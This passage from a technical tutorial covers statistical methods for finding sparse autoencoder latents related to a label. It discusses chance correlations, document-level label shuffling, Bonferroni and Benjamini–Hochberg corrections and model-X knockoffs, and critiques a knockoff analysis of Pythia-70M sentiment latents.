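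These scores suit a researcher who wants to classify documents, because a latent that is inactive on 99% of positive documents is little help. Someone looking for a specific concept should also consider the share of a latent's active documents that are positive. That share is unreliable for very rare latents. If half of all documents are positive and 1,000 unrelated latents are each active on five documents, about 31 of them will be active only on positive documents by chance. The neutrino study reported AUC, how often each latent was active, and the concentration of target events among its strongest activations together, so readers can check for both problems.

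### The largest of many chance correlations

Chance alone can produce a high score at the top of a long list. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how large the best correlation should be when none of the candidates is related to the outcome. If the $p$ candidates are independent of each other, then $n$ times the square of the largest correlation behaves like the largest of $p$ squared draws from a standard normal distribution. A rough approximation is

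$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}.$$

For 32,768 unrelated latents and 1,000 independent examples, the largest correlation is about 0.14. One search in twenty would produce a correlation above 0.15.

Reducing the number of candidates $p$ has a limited effect on the largest chance correlation, because $p$ appears only inside a logarithm. With 512 candidates, the correlation is still about 0.10. The number of examples matters much more. With 32,768 candidates and only 100 examples, the largest chance correlation is about 0.4.

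Combining latents makes the problem worse. By Fan and colleagues' formula, the best combination of ten unrelated latents out of 32,768 would have a correlation of about 0.38 with the label on the same 1,000 examples. In their own example, which uses gene activity in 90 people, a standard method chose 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. Chance alone could produce a correlation that high. If all the measurements were unrelated to that gene's activity and independent of each other, adding 25 of them one at a time, each chosen to explain as much of the remaining variation as possible, would give a correlation above 0.99.

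Real latents are correlated, so the largest score that arises by chance is usually somewhat smaller than the formula for independent candidates suggests. Fan and colleagues estimate this maximum with a bootstrap that keeps the correlations. Shuffling the labels is a simpler way to do much the same thing, provided the researcher shuffles the right units.

### Documents as the unit of analysis

The formula above requires independent examples, but tokens from the same document are not independent. A review of a war film may contain dozens of words about battles, and a latent for battles will be active on many of them. If the review happens to be positive, treating every token as a separate example counts that coincidence many times.

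The usual measure of this is the design effect. If each document has $m$ tokens, and two tokens from the same document have a correlation of $\rho$ in their activations, the variance of a class average is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 200 documents of 500 tokens each and a correlation of only 0.05 between tokens in the same document, the variance of the averages is about 26 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. The 100,000 tokens therefore estimate the averages about as precisely as 3,900 independent tokens would. The token-level test uses a standard error about five times too small, so about 70% of unrelated latents would pass it at the 0.05 level.

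One solution is to reduce each document to a single number per latent before testing, so that each document contributes one observation. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, records only whether a latent is active anywhere in a document, partly because the meaning of an activation's size is not well understood. With this measure or the maximum activation, long documents give a latent more chances to be active. If positive reviews tend to be longer, many latents will seem to follow sentiment. Averaging over tokens avoids this but dilutes the signal from a latent that responds to a single decisive word.

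The other solution is to shuffle the labels by document:

1. Compute every latent's score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the documents, so that all the tokens in a document still share a label, and recompute every score.
3. Repeat this $B$ times.
4. For each latent, count the shuffles in which its score was at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(1+\text{count})/(B+1)$.

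Burns and colleagues use the same formula in their randomisation test. Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the p-value valid with a finite number of shuffles and stops it from ever being zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. This is small enough for the 512 candidates in the hypothetical sentiment record, but with a Bonferroni correction for 4,000 candidates, no latent can pass unless the test uses at least 79,999 shuffles.

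Researchers should use the same shuffles for every latent, because this preserves the correlations between latents. They can then record the largest score across all latents in each shuffle. If no latent is related to the label, the top score on the unshuffled data has about a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile of these maxima.

The right unit to shuffle may be larger than a document. If one critic wrote 50 of the reviews, or one template generated 50 of the prompts, those texts are not independent either. The shuffle should reflect how the labels could have been assigned if they were unrelated to the latent. When labels vary within a document, as parts of speech do, a researcher can compute the difference in the latent's activation between labelled and unlabelled tokens in each document, then randomly flip the signs of these differences.

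### Three corrections

A researcher who has a valid p-value for each of $m$ latents can choose a threshold that corrects for the number of tests. The three standard methods differ in which error rate they limit and what they assume about dependence among the p-values.

**Bonferroni** limits the family-wise error rate (the probability of any false discovery) to $\alpha$:

1. Divide $\alpha$ by $m$.
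2. Select every latent with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$.

The Bonferroni correction works under any dependence between the tests, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Holm's version has the same guarantee and never selects fewer latents. It compares the smallest of the $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

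**Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate to $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le kq/m$.
3. Select the $k$ latents with the smallest p-values. If no $k$ qualifies, select none.

On average, at most about $mt$ unrelated latents have p-values at or below a threshold of $t$. If $k$ latents pass, the estimated share of false discoveries is $mt/k$, and the procedure uses the largest $t$ that keeps this estimate at or below $q$. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain form of positive dependence, in which small p-values for some latents do not make small p-values for others less likely.

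**Benjamini–Yekutieli** limits the false discovery rate under any dependence. It follows the same steps with $q$ divided by

$$c(m)=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m\approx \ln m+0.58.$$

For 4,000 latents, $c(m)$ is about 8.9, so a target of 10% becomes about 1.1%.

A small example with ten latents shows the difference, using $\alpha=0.05$ and $q=0.1$:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
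|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
| 8–10 | above 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.027–0.034 |

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Yekutieli select two latents. Benjamini–Hochberg selects six. It includes the fourth, whose p-value exceeds its own limit, because the sixth is within its limit and the procedure also selects every latent ranked above it.

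It is unclear whether latents meet the Benjamini–Hochberg assumption. In simulations by Burns and colleagues, the procedure kept the false discovery rate below its target, but they tested input features, not latents. Carlson argues that the dependence between latents is too complicated for methods that assume a known form. One reason for concern is that latents in a TopK autoencoder compete for a fixed number of places, which can make one less active when another is more active.

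Benjamini–Yekutieli is valid however the tests depend on each other, but it can lose most of the discoveries. Another option is to keep Benjamini–Hochberg and check it by shuffling the labels by document a few hundred times and running the whole selection on each shuffle. Any latent selected with shuffled labels is a false discovery, so Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% should select one or more latents in no more than about 10% of the shuffles. This tests only the case where no latent is related to the label, but a higher rate would be a clear warning.

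### An invented search through 4,000 latents

Suppose a dictionary has 4,000 latents, of which 40 are related to the label with $d=0.15$ and the other 3,960 are unrelated. The researcher has 2,000 independent documents, half of them positive. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the latents are independent of each other.

The test statistic of a real latent is on average $0.15\times\sqrt{2000}/2=3.35$. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires an absolute value above 1.96, so a real latent passes 92% of the time. We expect about 37 of the 40 real latents to pass, along with 5% of the 3,960 unrelated latents, which is 198. The researcher selects about 235 latents, and 84% of them are false positives.

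Better detection of the real latents would hardly change this. In a similar example from Carlson, the tests find all 100 real latents among 10,000 candidates, but about 83% of the latents they select are still false positives.

Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% gives a p-value threshold of about 0.0005. Real latents pass it 45% of the time, which gives 18 real discoveries, and $3{,}960\times0.0005$ gives about 2 false ones. The table shows the expected results of several rules applied to the same ranking.

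| Rule | Smallest $d$ selected | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 0.09 | 37 | 198 |
| Top 100 | 0.11 | 33 | 67 |
| Top 40 | 0.13 | 27 | 13 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 0.16 | 18 | 2 |
| Top 10 | 0.18 | almost 10 | fewer than 1 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | 0.19 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.20 | 6 | 0.05 |

If the p-values come from the score used for ranking, every correction rule takes latents from the top of the same list. The rules differ only in where they cut the list and what the researcher can say about the error rate. A correction therefore never moves a real latent above a false one. If the order is poor, perhaps because the score favours common latents or the label is confounded with length, the corrected list has the same problem.

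Even if we knew that exactly 40 latents were real, selecting the top 40 would include about 13 false ones. The highest measured $d$ among the unrelated latents is typically about 0.17, which is above the true value for the real latents. Every latent that passes Bonferroni has a measured $d$ of at least 0.195, also above the true value, so the selected effects are inflated and need to be measured again on new data.

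More data can improve the ranking itself. With 8,000 documents instead of 2,000, the average statistic of a real latent doubles to 6.7, and almost all 40 real latents would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

The harm from skipping the correction depends on how many candidates are real. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested latents from a model that predicts protein structure. For each latent, a judge tried to pick the odd one out among five stretches of sequence, four of which activated the latent. Of 141 latents, 61 beat the chance rate of 20% at an uncorrected p below 0.05. Chance would account for at most about seven of these, so most of the 61 were probably genuine. The study still used a stricter rule, requiring 50% accuracy, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.001 or less and, unlike a correction alone, also sets a minimum effect size.

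### What each list allows a researcher to say

Selecting the 40 top-ranked features does not control the error rate. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures control error rates over repeated use, but neither guarantees a limit on the share of false discoveries in a particular list.

Researchers who want a statement about their own list can use other error rates. Carlson limits the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries, using a bootstrap that allows for correlations between latents to estimate the thresholds. One application used answers from 758 people in an experiment on explanations of inflation, comparing those who had read an expert's account with those who had not. A Bonferroni correction selected 97 of the 5,420 latents as differing between the groups. When the probability of any false discovery was limited to 5%, the bootstrap selected 106, so allowing for the correlations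 added few latents. When the probability of five or more false discoveries was limited to 5%, it selected 162.

In the last case, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most 4 of the 162 are false. Carlson also gives a rule for extending the list while keeping the share of false discoveries at or below 10% with the same confidence. Here we could add the next 13 latents, because even if all 13 were false, the total would be at most 17 of 175, or 9.7%. Enkhbayar would have needed such a guarantee to support the claim about the 129 sentiment latents. Carlson's guarantee is for large samples, but in simulations based on real latents it held for all but the smallest samples.

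Tolerating a few errors can help considerably when the effects are weak. In another experiment, with 673 people, both Bonferroni and the stricter bootstrap selected only three latents, none with a good description. Allowing up to four false discoveries increased the selection to 17 latents, several of which concerned supply, demand and consumer spending.

All these statements also depend on counting every test. Someone who searches 26 layers with 16,384 latents each has 425,984 candidates, even if the write-up covers only one layer. Counting them all raises the Bonferroni cut-off for $d$ moderately, from 0.195 for 4,000 candidates to 0.237 for 425,984, with 2,000 documents. Guo and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each of their eleven tasks, which gives a guarantee for each task. A researcher who did this and then reported only the tasks with interesting results would lose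 that guarantee.

### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is often enough for exploration, because a false lead wastes only the time needed to rule it out. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for listing concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as unexpected properties of a text that predict an outcome.

A strict correction can be a mistake if the follow-up is quick and conclusive. In the invented search, suppose that testing a latent on new documents takes a minute and gives a clear answer. Checking the top 40 would confirm about 27 real latents and waste 13 minutes on the others. Checking only the Benjamini–Hochberg list would save 20 minutes but miss 9 of those 27. This reasoning requires a follow-up that can reject a latent, and reading the latent's strongest examples often can't do that.

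A ranking is not enough to support a claim about the number of features, and often a correction for the number tested is not enough either. The share of candidates selected is a poor estimate of the share that are real. In the invented search, 1% of the latents are real, but the rules in the table select between 0.15% and almost 6%. A standard estimate of the number of real latents is the total number tested minus twice the number of p-values above 0.5, since nearly all of those p-values come from unrelated latents. Here the estimate would average 40, but its standard deviation would be about 63, so it would be useless.

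Near-duplicates add to the difficulty. In a third experiment, on why someone might oppose defunding the police, Carlson's strict analysis selected five latents. They were described as references to the *Washington Post* as a source, the word "article", reading an article, articles as persuasive sources, and phrases for what an article says. Statistically these count as five discoveries, but most readers would call them one finding.

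Claims of absence are harder still to support. Bonferroni misses about 34 of the 40 real latents in the invented search, so a latent's absence from the list is very weak evidence that it is unrelated to the label. Anyone claiming that no latent follows the label should report how large an effect the data can exclude. With 2,000 documents, a confidence interval for one latent's $d$ extends about 0.09 either side of the estimate, or 0.195 if the intervals must hold for all 4,000 latents at once. A latent with a measured $d$ of 0.05 could therefore still have a true value of 0.15.

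Unattended pipelines also need a correction. Suppose a program searches for latents related to each of 200 concepts and passes the results to another program that steers the model. If a concept has no related latent, a top-ten rule still returns ten latents, which nobody checks. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% returns nothing for such a concept about nine times out of ten, if its assumptions hold.

### Filtering before testing

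Each additional candidate makes the correction stricter, so removing some before testing can help. The test remains valid if the filter ignores the labels. If a latent is unrelated to the label, we cannot infer from how often or how strongly it is active whether its activity falls on positive or negative documents. Its p-value therefore has the same distribution with or without the filter. Guo and colleagues kept latents whose frequency of activity fell within a range chosen without reference to the outcome, which left between 329 and 679 latents in each model before they applied Benjamini–Hochberg.

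In the invented search, a label-blind filter that removed 3,000 of the unrelated latents and none of the real ones would let Benjamini–Hochberg find about 26 real latents instead of 18, with 3 false ones. If the filter also removed three-quarters of the real latents, only four or five real ones would reach the final list, although the error rate would still be controlled.

Some latents can safely be removed because they are active on too few documents to reach the significance threshold. If a latent is active on only 10 of the 2,000 documents, all of them positive, its p-value is about 0.002. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for 4,000 candidates, a latent that is active only on positive documents must be active on at least 18, so removing rarer latents loses no discoveries. Carlson drops latents that are never active in the sample for the same reason.

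A filter that uses the labels invalidates the test unless the researcher accounts for the filtering. Suppose all 4,000 latents are unrelated to the label. The researcher keeps the 400 with the largest class differences and tests them on the same documents. Their p-values are the smallest tenth of the original set, so they are spread between 0 and about 0.1. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, correcting for only 400 tests, compares the largest of these p-values with 0.1. About half the time it is slightly below 0.1, and the procedure selects all 400 latents. Bonferroni is less affected, but its chance of a false discovery is still 39% instead of 5%.

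Researchers can fix this by filtering on one set of documents and testing on another, or by correcting for all 4,000 candidates. Carlson avoids filtering by labels because filtering narrows the search, gives the researcher another choice to make, and may remove latents that have large effects but explain little of the variation.

It can be hard to spot when a filter uses the labels. For example, requiring a latent to be active on at least 20 positive documents favours latents that happen to be more active on positive documents. The rule should instead count all documents on which the latent is active, whatever their label. Choosing a layer because its top latents look clearest also filters latents using the labels.

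Even a filter that doesn't use labels can change the answer to a research question. The Boltz-1 study first compared the most and least stable latents after matching them on how often they were active, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had restricted both groups to high activation frequencies, where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, so there was little difference to find.

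## Using knockoffs when features are correlated

Correcting for the number of tests guards against chance associations, but a latent can still pass because it is correlated with another latent that is related to the label. Suppose latent A has a correlation of 0.3 with the sentiment label, and latent C has a correlation of 0.6 with A and is related to the label only through A. C then has a correlation of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with the label. In 4,096 independent sentences, this gives a t statistic of about 12, while the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents is below 5. Fifty latents like C would all pass, and more sentences would only raise their t statistics.

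C's association is real, so selecting C is a false discovery only if we claim that each selected latent adds information beyond the others. In simulations by Candès and colleagues, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to one-at-a-time tests quickly exceeded the target false discovery rate for that claim as the correlations grew.

Fitting one model with every candidate and using each coefficient's p-value is an unreliable alternative when there are many candidates relative to the number of examples, because the usual formulas for these p-values fail. Candès and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with 200 variables and 500 observations. A variable with no effect had a p-value below 0.001 in 1.5–2.3% of their simulations, which is 15 to 23 times too often.

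Model-X knockoffs, the method they propose instead, does not use p-values. It compares each latent with a synthetic copy of itself.

### How the copies work

Let $X=(X_1,\dots,X_p)$ be the activations of the candidate latents and $Y$ the label. The copies $\tilde X=(\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_p)$ have to meet two conditions:

- Exchange: swapping any set of latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged, so $(X,\tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)}\overset{d}{=}(X,\tilde X)$ for every set $S$.
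- No use of the labels: the program that generates the copies never sees $Y$, so $\tilde X\perp Y\mid X$.

Because of the exchange condition, the copy of C has the same correlation with A as C does. If C appears related to sentiment only because it is correlated with A, its copy will appear equally related to sentiment.

The researcher then fits a single model to the latents and copies together, usually a regression with an L1 penalty, and computes

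$$W_j=|\hat\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy. Other measures of importance are allowed, as long as swapping a latent with its copy reverses the sign of its own $W$ and leaves the rest alone.

If a latent adds no information, its $W$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The argument has three steps:

1. Swap the latent with its copy. The exchange condition means that the distribution of the activations doesn't change. Their relation to the label doesn't change either, because neither the latent nor the copy adds information about it.
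2. The swap turns $W_j$ into $-W_j$ and changes nothing else, so the two values are equally likely.
3. The same holds for any set of such latents swapped at once. Given the sizes of all the $W$ values, the signs of the null latents are therefore independent flips of a fair coin.

So the number of large negative values estimates the number of null latents with large positive values. This works no matter how the label depends on the latents, but it requires knowing the distribution of the latents well enough to generate the copies.

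### Gaussian copies

Copies are easy to generate if the latents follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. For latents with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix $\Sigma$, Candès and colleagues draw the copies from

$$\tilde X\mid X\sim \mathcal N\big(X-D\Sigma^{-1}X,\; 2D-D\Sigma^{-1}D\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_1,\dots,s_p$. The correlation between a latent and its copy is $1-s_j$, so a larger $s_j$ makes them easier to tell apart.

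Two latents with a correlation of 0.9 show how this works. The largest value of $s$ that both can share is 0.2, and the formula gives

$$\tilde X_1=-0.05X_1+0.95X_2+\text{noise}.$$

The copy of the first latent consists mostly of the second latent plus noise. Its correlation with the second latent is 0.9, the same as the original's, and its correlation with the original is 0.8.

If every latent has the same $s$, then $s$ can be at most $2\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some weighted combination of the latents barely varies. For two latents with correlation $r$, it is $1-r$, so when $r = 0.99$, $s$ is at most 0.02 and each copy has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original.

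The method loses most of its power when the copies are this similar to the originals. If importance is the covariance with the label, the expected gap in importance between a relevant latent and its copy is proportional to $s$, while the noise in the gap is proportional to $\sqrt s$. Power therefore depends on the number of examples multiplied by $s$, so 4,096 sentences with $s=0.02$ give about as much power as 82 sentences with $s=1$. A single pair of exact duplicates among the candidates makes $\lambda_{\min}$ zero, so every latent gets a copy identical to itself, every $W$ is zero, and the method selects nothing.

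Letting $s$ differ between latents reduces the damage, because only the overlapping latents need a small $s$. In a genetic data set, Candès and colleagues raised the average $s$ from 0.08 to 0.57 this way.

### A worked example with sixteen latents

The knockoff+ rule converts the $W$ values into a list. For a target false discovery rate of $q$, it uses the smallest threshold $t>0$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q,$$

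and selects every latent with $W_j\ge t$. If no threshold qualifies, it selects none.

The table applies the rule to sixteen invented latents, sorted by the size of $W$. Each row uses that size as the threshold.

| Rank | W | Positive values at least this large | Negative values at least this large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
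| 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −0.9 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 12 | −0.35 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 13 | 0.3 | 11 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 14 | −0.2 | 11 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 15 | −0.15 | 11 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 12 | 4 | 0.42 |

At $q=0.2$, the ratio is low enough at thresholds of 1.1 and 0.4. The rule uses the smaller threshold and selects ten latents. At $q=0.1$, no row qualifies, so the rule selects no latents.

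### The shortest possible list

The numerator of the ratio is never less than 1. If the rule selects $R$ latents, the ratio is at least $1/R$, and it can be at most $q$ only if

$$R\ge \frac1q.$$

Knockoff+ selects either no latents or at least 5 at $q=0.2$, 10 at $q=0.1$, and 20 at $q=0.05$. Each large negative value raises this minimum by $1/q$.

This makes the method a poor choice for a concept that only a few latents represent. Suppose that six latents carry information about the label and have the six largest $W$ values, all positive. At $q=0.1$, the rule can select them only if the next four latents, all null, also have positive values. This happens one time in sixteen, and the list then includes at least four false discoveries. Otherwise, the rule almost always selects nothing. The average share of false discoveries stays well below 10%, as guaranteed, but only because the list is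 usually empty. Knockoffs also selected nothing in a comparison on GPT-2, described later.

Dropping the "1+" from the numerator allows shorter lists but weakens the guarantee, which then applies to the expected ratio of false discoveries to $R+1/q$. At $q=0.1$, a list of five latents with three false ones would count as 3/15, or 20%, instead of 60%.

Another option without a minimum is the conditional randomisation test, also from Candès and colleagues. It repeatedly replaces one latent with random draws from its distribution given the others, refits the model each time, and counts how often the replacement looks at least as important as the original. This gives an ordinary p-value for whether the latent adds information beyond the others. In a simulation with 600 variables, the test was somewhat more powerful than knockoffs but took about three years of computing time, compared with six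 hours for knockoffs. It may be practical for a shortlist of a few dozen latents.

### From network inputs to latents

Researchers first combined knockoffs with neural networks to choose among a network's inputs, such as genes. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, found that giving an ordinary network both the inputs and their knockoff copies often left it with almost no power to detect the relevant inputs. They added a first layer in which each input competes directly with its copy. In one simulation with 400 inputs and a nonlinear outcome, DeepPINK found all 10 relevant inputs, while the ordinary network found none.

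Two recent papers continue the work on selecting inputs. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) ranks inputs by how large a penalty it takes to set their weights to zero. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) proves approximate control of the false discovery rate for many kinds of network, but under a strong symmetry assumption about the input data.

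Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder latents in November 2025, in the Pythia-70M sentiment search described earlier. After collecting activations on 4,096 sentences and keeping 512 latents, Enkhbayar:

1. Estimated the covariance matrix of the 512 latents from the same sentences, adding 0.002 to each diagonal entry for numerical stability.
2. Drew one set of Gaussian copies, using the same $s$ for every latent.
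3. Fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 columns and computed $W$ for each latent.
4. Applied knockoff+ at $q=0.1$, which gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents.

The $W$ values ranged from −0.445 to 1.553, and 332 of the 512 were positive. The highest-ranked latent was active on 74% of the sentences. Testing whether a latent adds information, while allowing for correlation between latents, is an advance on ranking latents by correlation, but the results do not fully support several of the study's conclusions.

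### Which of the conclusions hold

Enkhbayar states that the method controls the false discovery rate "regardless of the underlying distribution", but the copies are generated as if the latents were Gaussian. Sparse activations are far from Gaussian because they are never negative and are usually exactly zero. The third-ranked latent was inactive on about 95% of the sentences, but its copy includes Gaussian noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The exchange condition fails because the zeros distinguish the latent from its copy. The copies match the latents only in their means and approximately in their covariances. That may be enough for a logistic regression, but Enkhbayar reports no test of this.

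Even with perfect copies, the share of false discoveries among these 129 latents could exceed the 10% target. The threshold implies that 11 latents had a $W$ of −0.158 or less, since $(1+11)/129$ is 9.3% and one more would have raised the ratio to 10.1%. With fair coin flips, the number of false discoveries should behave roughly like the number of heads before the twelfth tail. That number averages 12 and falls between 4 and 23 about 95% of the time, so the share could easily be from 3% to 18%.

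Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of latents that missed the threshold are noise. Duplicates that hide each other are one reason to doubt this, and the signs of $W$ are another. Of the 372 latents with $W$ between −0.158 and 0.158, 203 had positive values and 169 had negative or zero values. If these latents were all noise, a surplus of positive values this large would occur only about 4% of the time, so some of them probably carry a little information about sentiment.

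About half of all null latents should have negative $W$ values, and some of these will be large in magnitude. The rule depends on this, because it uses the negative values to estimate the number of false discoveries. Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative values as actively misleading patterns that the method correctly rejected, but a latent at −0.445 may be an ordinary null latent whose copy happened to get the larger coefficient.

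Enkhbayar compares the $W$ values of selected and rejected latents and reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 as evidence of a clear separation, but any list split at a threshold will show a large difference of this kind. If we drew 512 values from a normal distribution and split off the top 25%, the same formula would give a d of about 2.7. Enkhbayar also divides the average selected value by the average size of the rejected ones and gets 5.4, compared with about 2 for normal noise. This higher ratio suggests there is some signal, but it doesn't show which latents carry it.

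The 77.4% accuracy is hard to interpret because the study gives two accounts of which latents the classifier used. According to a figure caption, it used only the selected latents, but according to the main text, it used all 512 latents and their copies. The difference matters because accuracy was measured on the training sentences. An unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 balanced training sentences right. With 129 noise columns chosen in advance, it would get about 57%. The L1 penalty would lower both percentages, and choosing the columns on the same sentences would raise the 57%.

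Enkhbayar expects the selected latents to replicate on new data, but does not report results on held-out sentences or from a second draw of the copies. The study also does not report the smallest eigenvalue or the value of $s$, so readers cannot tell how similar the copies were to the originals.

The latent numbers in the study go up to 27,082, which confirms that the mistake noted earlier is in the expansion factor, not the dictionary size.

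### Copies from an estimated distribution

The exact distribution of the latents is never known, so the best argument for knockoffs is evidence that approximate copies are good enough. Candès and colleagues tested this with 1,500 Gaussian variables and 800 observations. With a covariance estimate that was off by nearly 50%, the results were almost the same as with the true covariances. When they used estimates closer to the raw sample covariances, the method became too conservative and lost power, but the false discovery rate never exceeded its target.

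They also used Gaussian copies for real genetic variables that take only the values 0, 1 and 2, paired with artificial outcomes, and the error rate again stayed under control. These variables are closer to sparse latents than Gaussian ones are. But a latent that is zero on 95% of sentences and large on the rest is more extreme, and *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) points to heavy-tailed examples in which matching only means and covariances failed to control the error rate.

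Barber and colleagues also prove a general limit on the damage. For each null latent, they define a quantity $\widehat{KL}_j$ that measures how strongly the observed data distinguish the latent from its copy. For any $\epsilon\ge 0$,

$$\text{FDR}\le q\,e^{\epsilon}+P\Big(\max_{j\text{ null}}\widehat{KL}_j>\epsilon\Big).$$

If every $\widehat{KL}_j$ is almost certain to be below 0.5, a target false discovery rate of 10% guarantees an actual rate of at most about 16.5%. The theorem assumes that the true and estimated distributions allow the same set of values, so it does not cover Gaussian copies of latents that are often exactly zero.

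The guarantee requires very accurate estimates even for Gaussian variables. With 4,096 examples and 512 variables, keeping $\widehat{KL}_j$ below 0.5 requires a relative error of less than about 0.0008 in each column of the estimated inverse covariance matrix. This worst-case requirement covers every possible importance measure, including ones designed to detect the copies, so the actual error rate is usually lower. *ARK* (2023) uses a different measure of closeness and proves that the error rate approaches its target in large samples under conditions that can be much easier to meet.

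Estimating the covariances from more data would help. The extra examples don't need labels, but they must resemble the labelled ones. Barber and colleagues' calculation implies that if each latent depends directly on about ten others, the number of unlabelled examples should be much larger than $4{,}096\times10\times(\ln 512)^2$, or 1.6 million. That would be too many patients for a genetic study, but it is a manageable number of sentences for a small language model.

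Deep networks can also learn to generate copies without assuming a Gaussian distribution. Shen, Yan and Zhao say in *DeepDRK* that these generators tend to drift towards reproducing the original variables exactly. Each combination of values for the other variables normally occurs only once in the data, so a flexible network can satisfy the exchange condition by reproducing the value that goes with it. DeepDRK penalises dependence between the variables and their copies, then mixes values from other randomly chosen examples into the copies. In one test with 200 observations and a target false discovery rate of 10%, four earlier generators had rates between 39% and 77%, while DeepDRK had 12%. The results varied with the type of data, and KnockoffGAN, which had the 39% rate in this test, stayed below 10% on four other artificial distributions.

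Researchers can test the whole procedure, whichever copies they use, by keeping the real activations and inventing the labels. They choose, say, 40 latents, generate labels that depend only on those, run the search, and calculate the fraction of selected latents that are not among the 40. The average fraction over repeated runs with different choices estimates the false discovery rate for that dictionary and kind of text. This test would show whether Gaussian copies are good enough for sparse latents, at least for labels like the invented ones.

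### Combining several draws

The copies are random, so a second draw on the same data can select different latents. Candès and colleagues ran knockoffs ten times on genetic data from 4,913 people, about 1,900 of whom had Crohn's disease. Each run selected 18 groups of genetic variants on average, but 38 groups appeared at least once and only 5 appeared every time.

The groups selected more often were also more credible. Of the 18 groups selected in at least half of the runs, 13 overlapped with or were close to a region found in a study about ten times as large, compared with only 7 of the 20 groups selected less often. A single run would not have shown which selections were fragile.

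A simple way to combine draws is to keep the latents selected in, for example, at least half of them. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020), in *Derandomizing Knockoffs*, prove that a version of this limits the expected number of false discoveries, but it has no proven limit on the false discovery rate. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, restore that limit by giving each selection a weight:

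1. In each draw, give every selected latent a score of $p/(1+N)$, where $p$ is the number of candidates and $N$ is the number of latents with a $W$ at or below minus the threshold. Give every other latent 0.
2. Average each latent's scores over the draws.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th highest average is at least $p/(qk)$, and select the top $k$ latents.

The scores are a type of e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid when averaged, no matter how the draws depend on each other. In the sixteen-latent example, each selected latent scores $16/2=8$, which meets the required $16/(0.2\times10)=8$. If a second draw selected nothing, the averages would fall to 4 and the combined list would be empty. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) identifies this loss of power as a general drawback of averaging. In Ren and Barber's own experiments, however,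 power was comparable to that of ordinary knockoffs and the selections varied far less.

Combining draws removes only the randomness of the copies, not that of the sentences or the autoencoder's training.

### Grouping near-duplicates

Near-duplicate latents are hard to tell apart using the data, so the researcher can select whole groups instead of individual latents. Selecting a group then means claiming that at least one latent in it adds information beyond what the other groups provide.

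In the Crohn's disease study, Candès and colleagues grouped 377,749 genetic variants until no two groups contained variants with an estimated correlation above 0.5. This left 71,145 groups, and they ran knockoffs on one representative from each. Grouping also raises the smallest eigenvalue, so the copies differ more from the originals and the method gains power.

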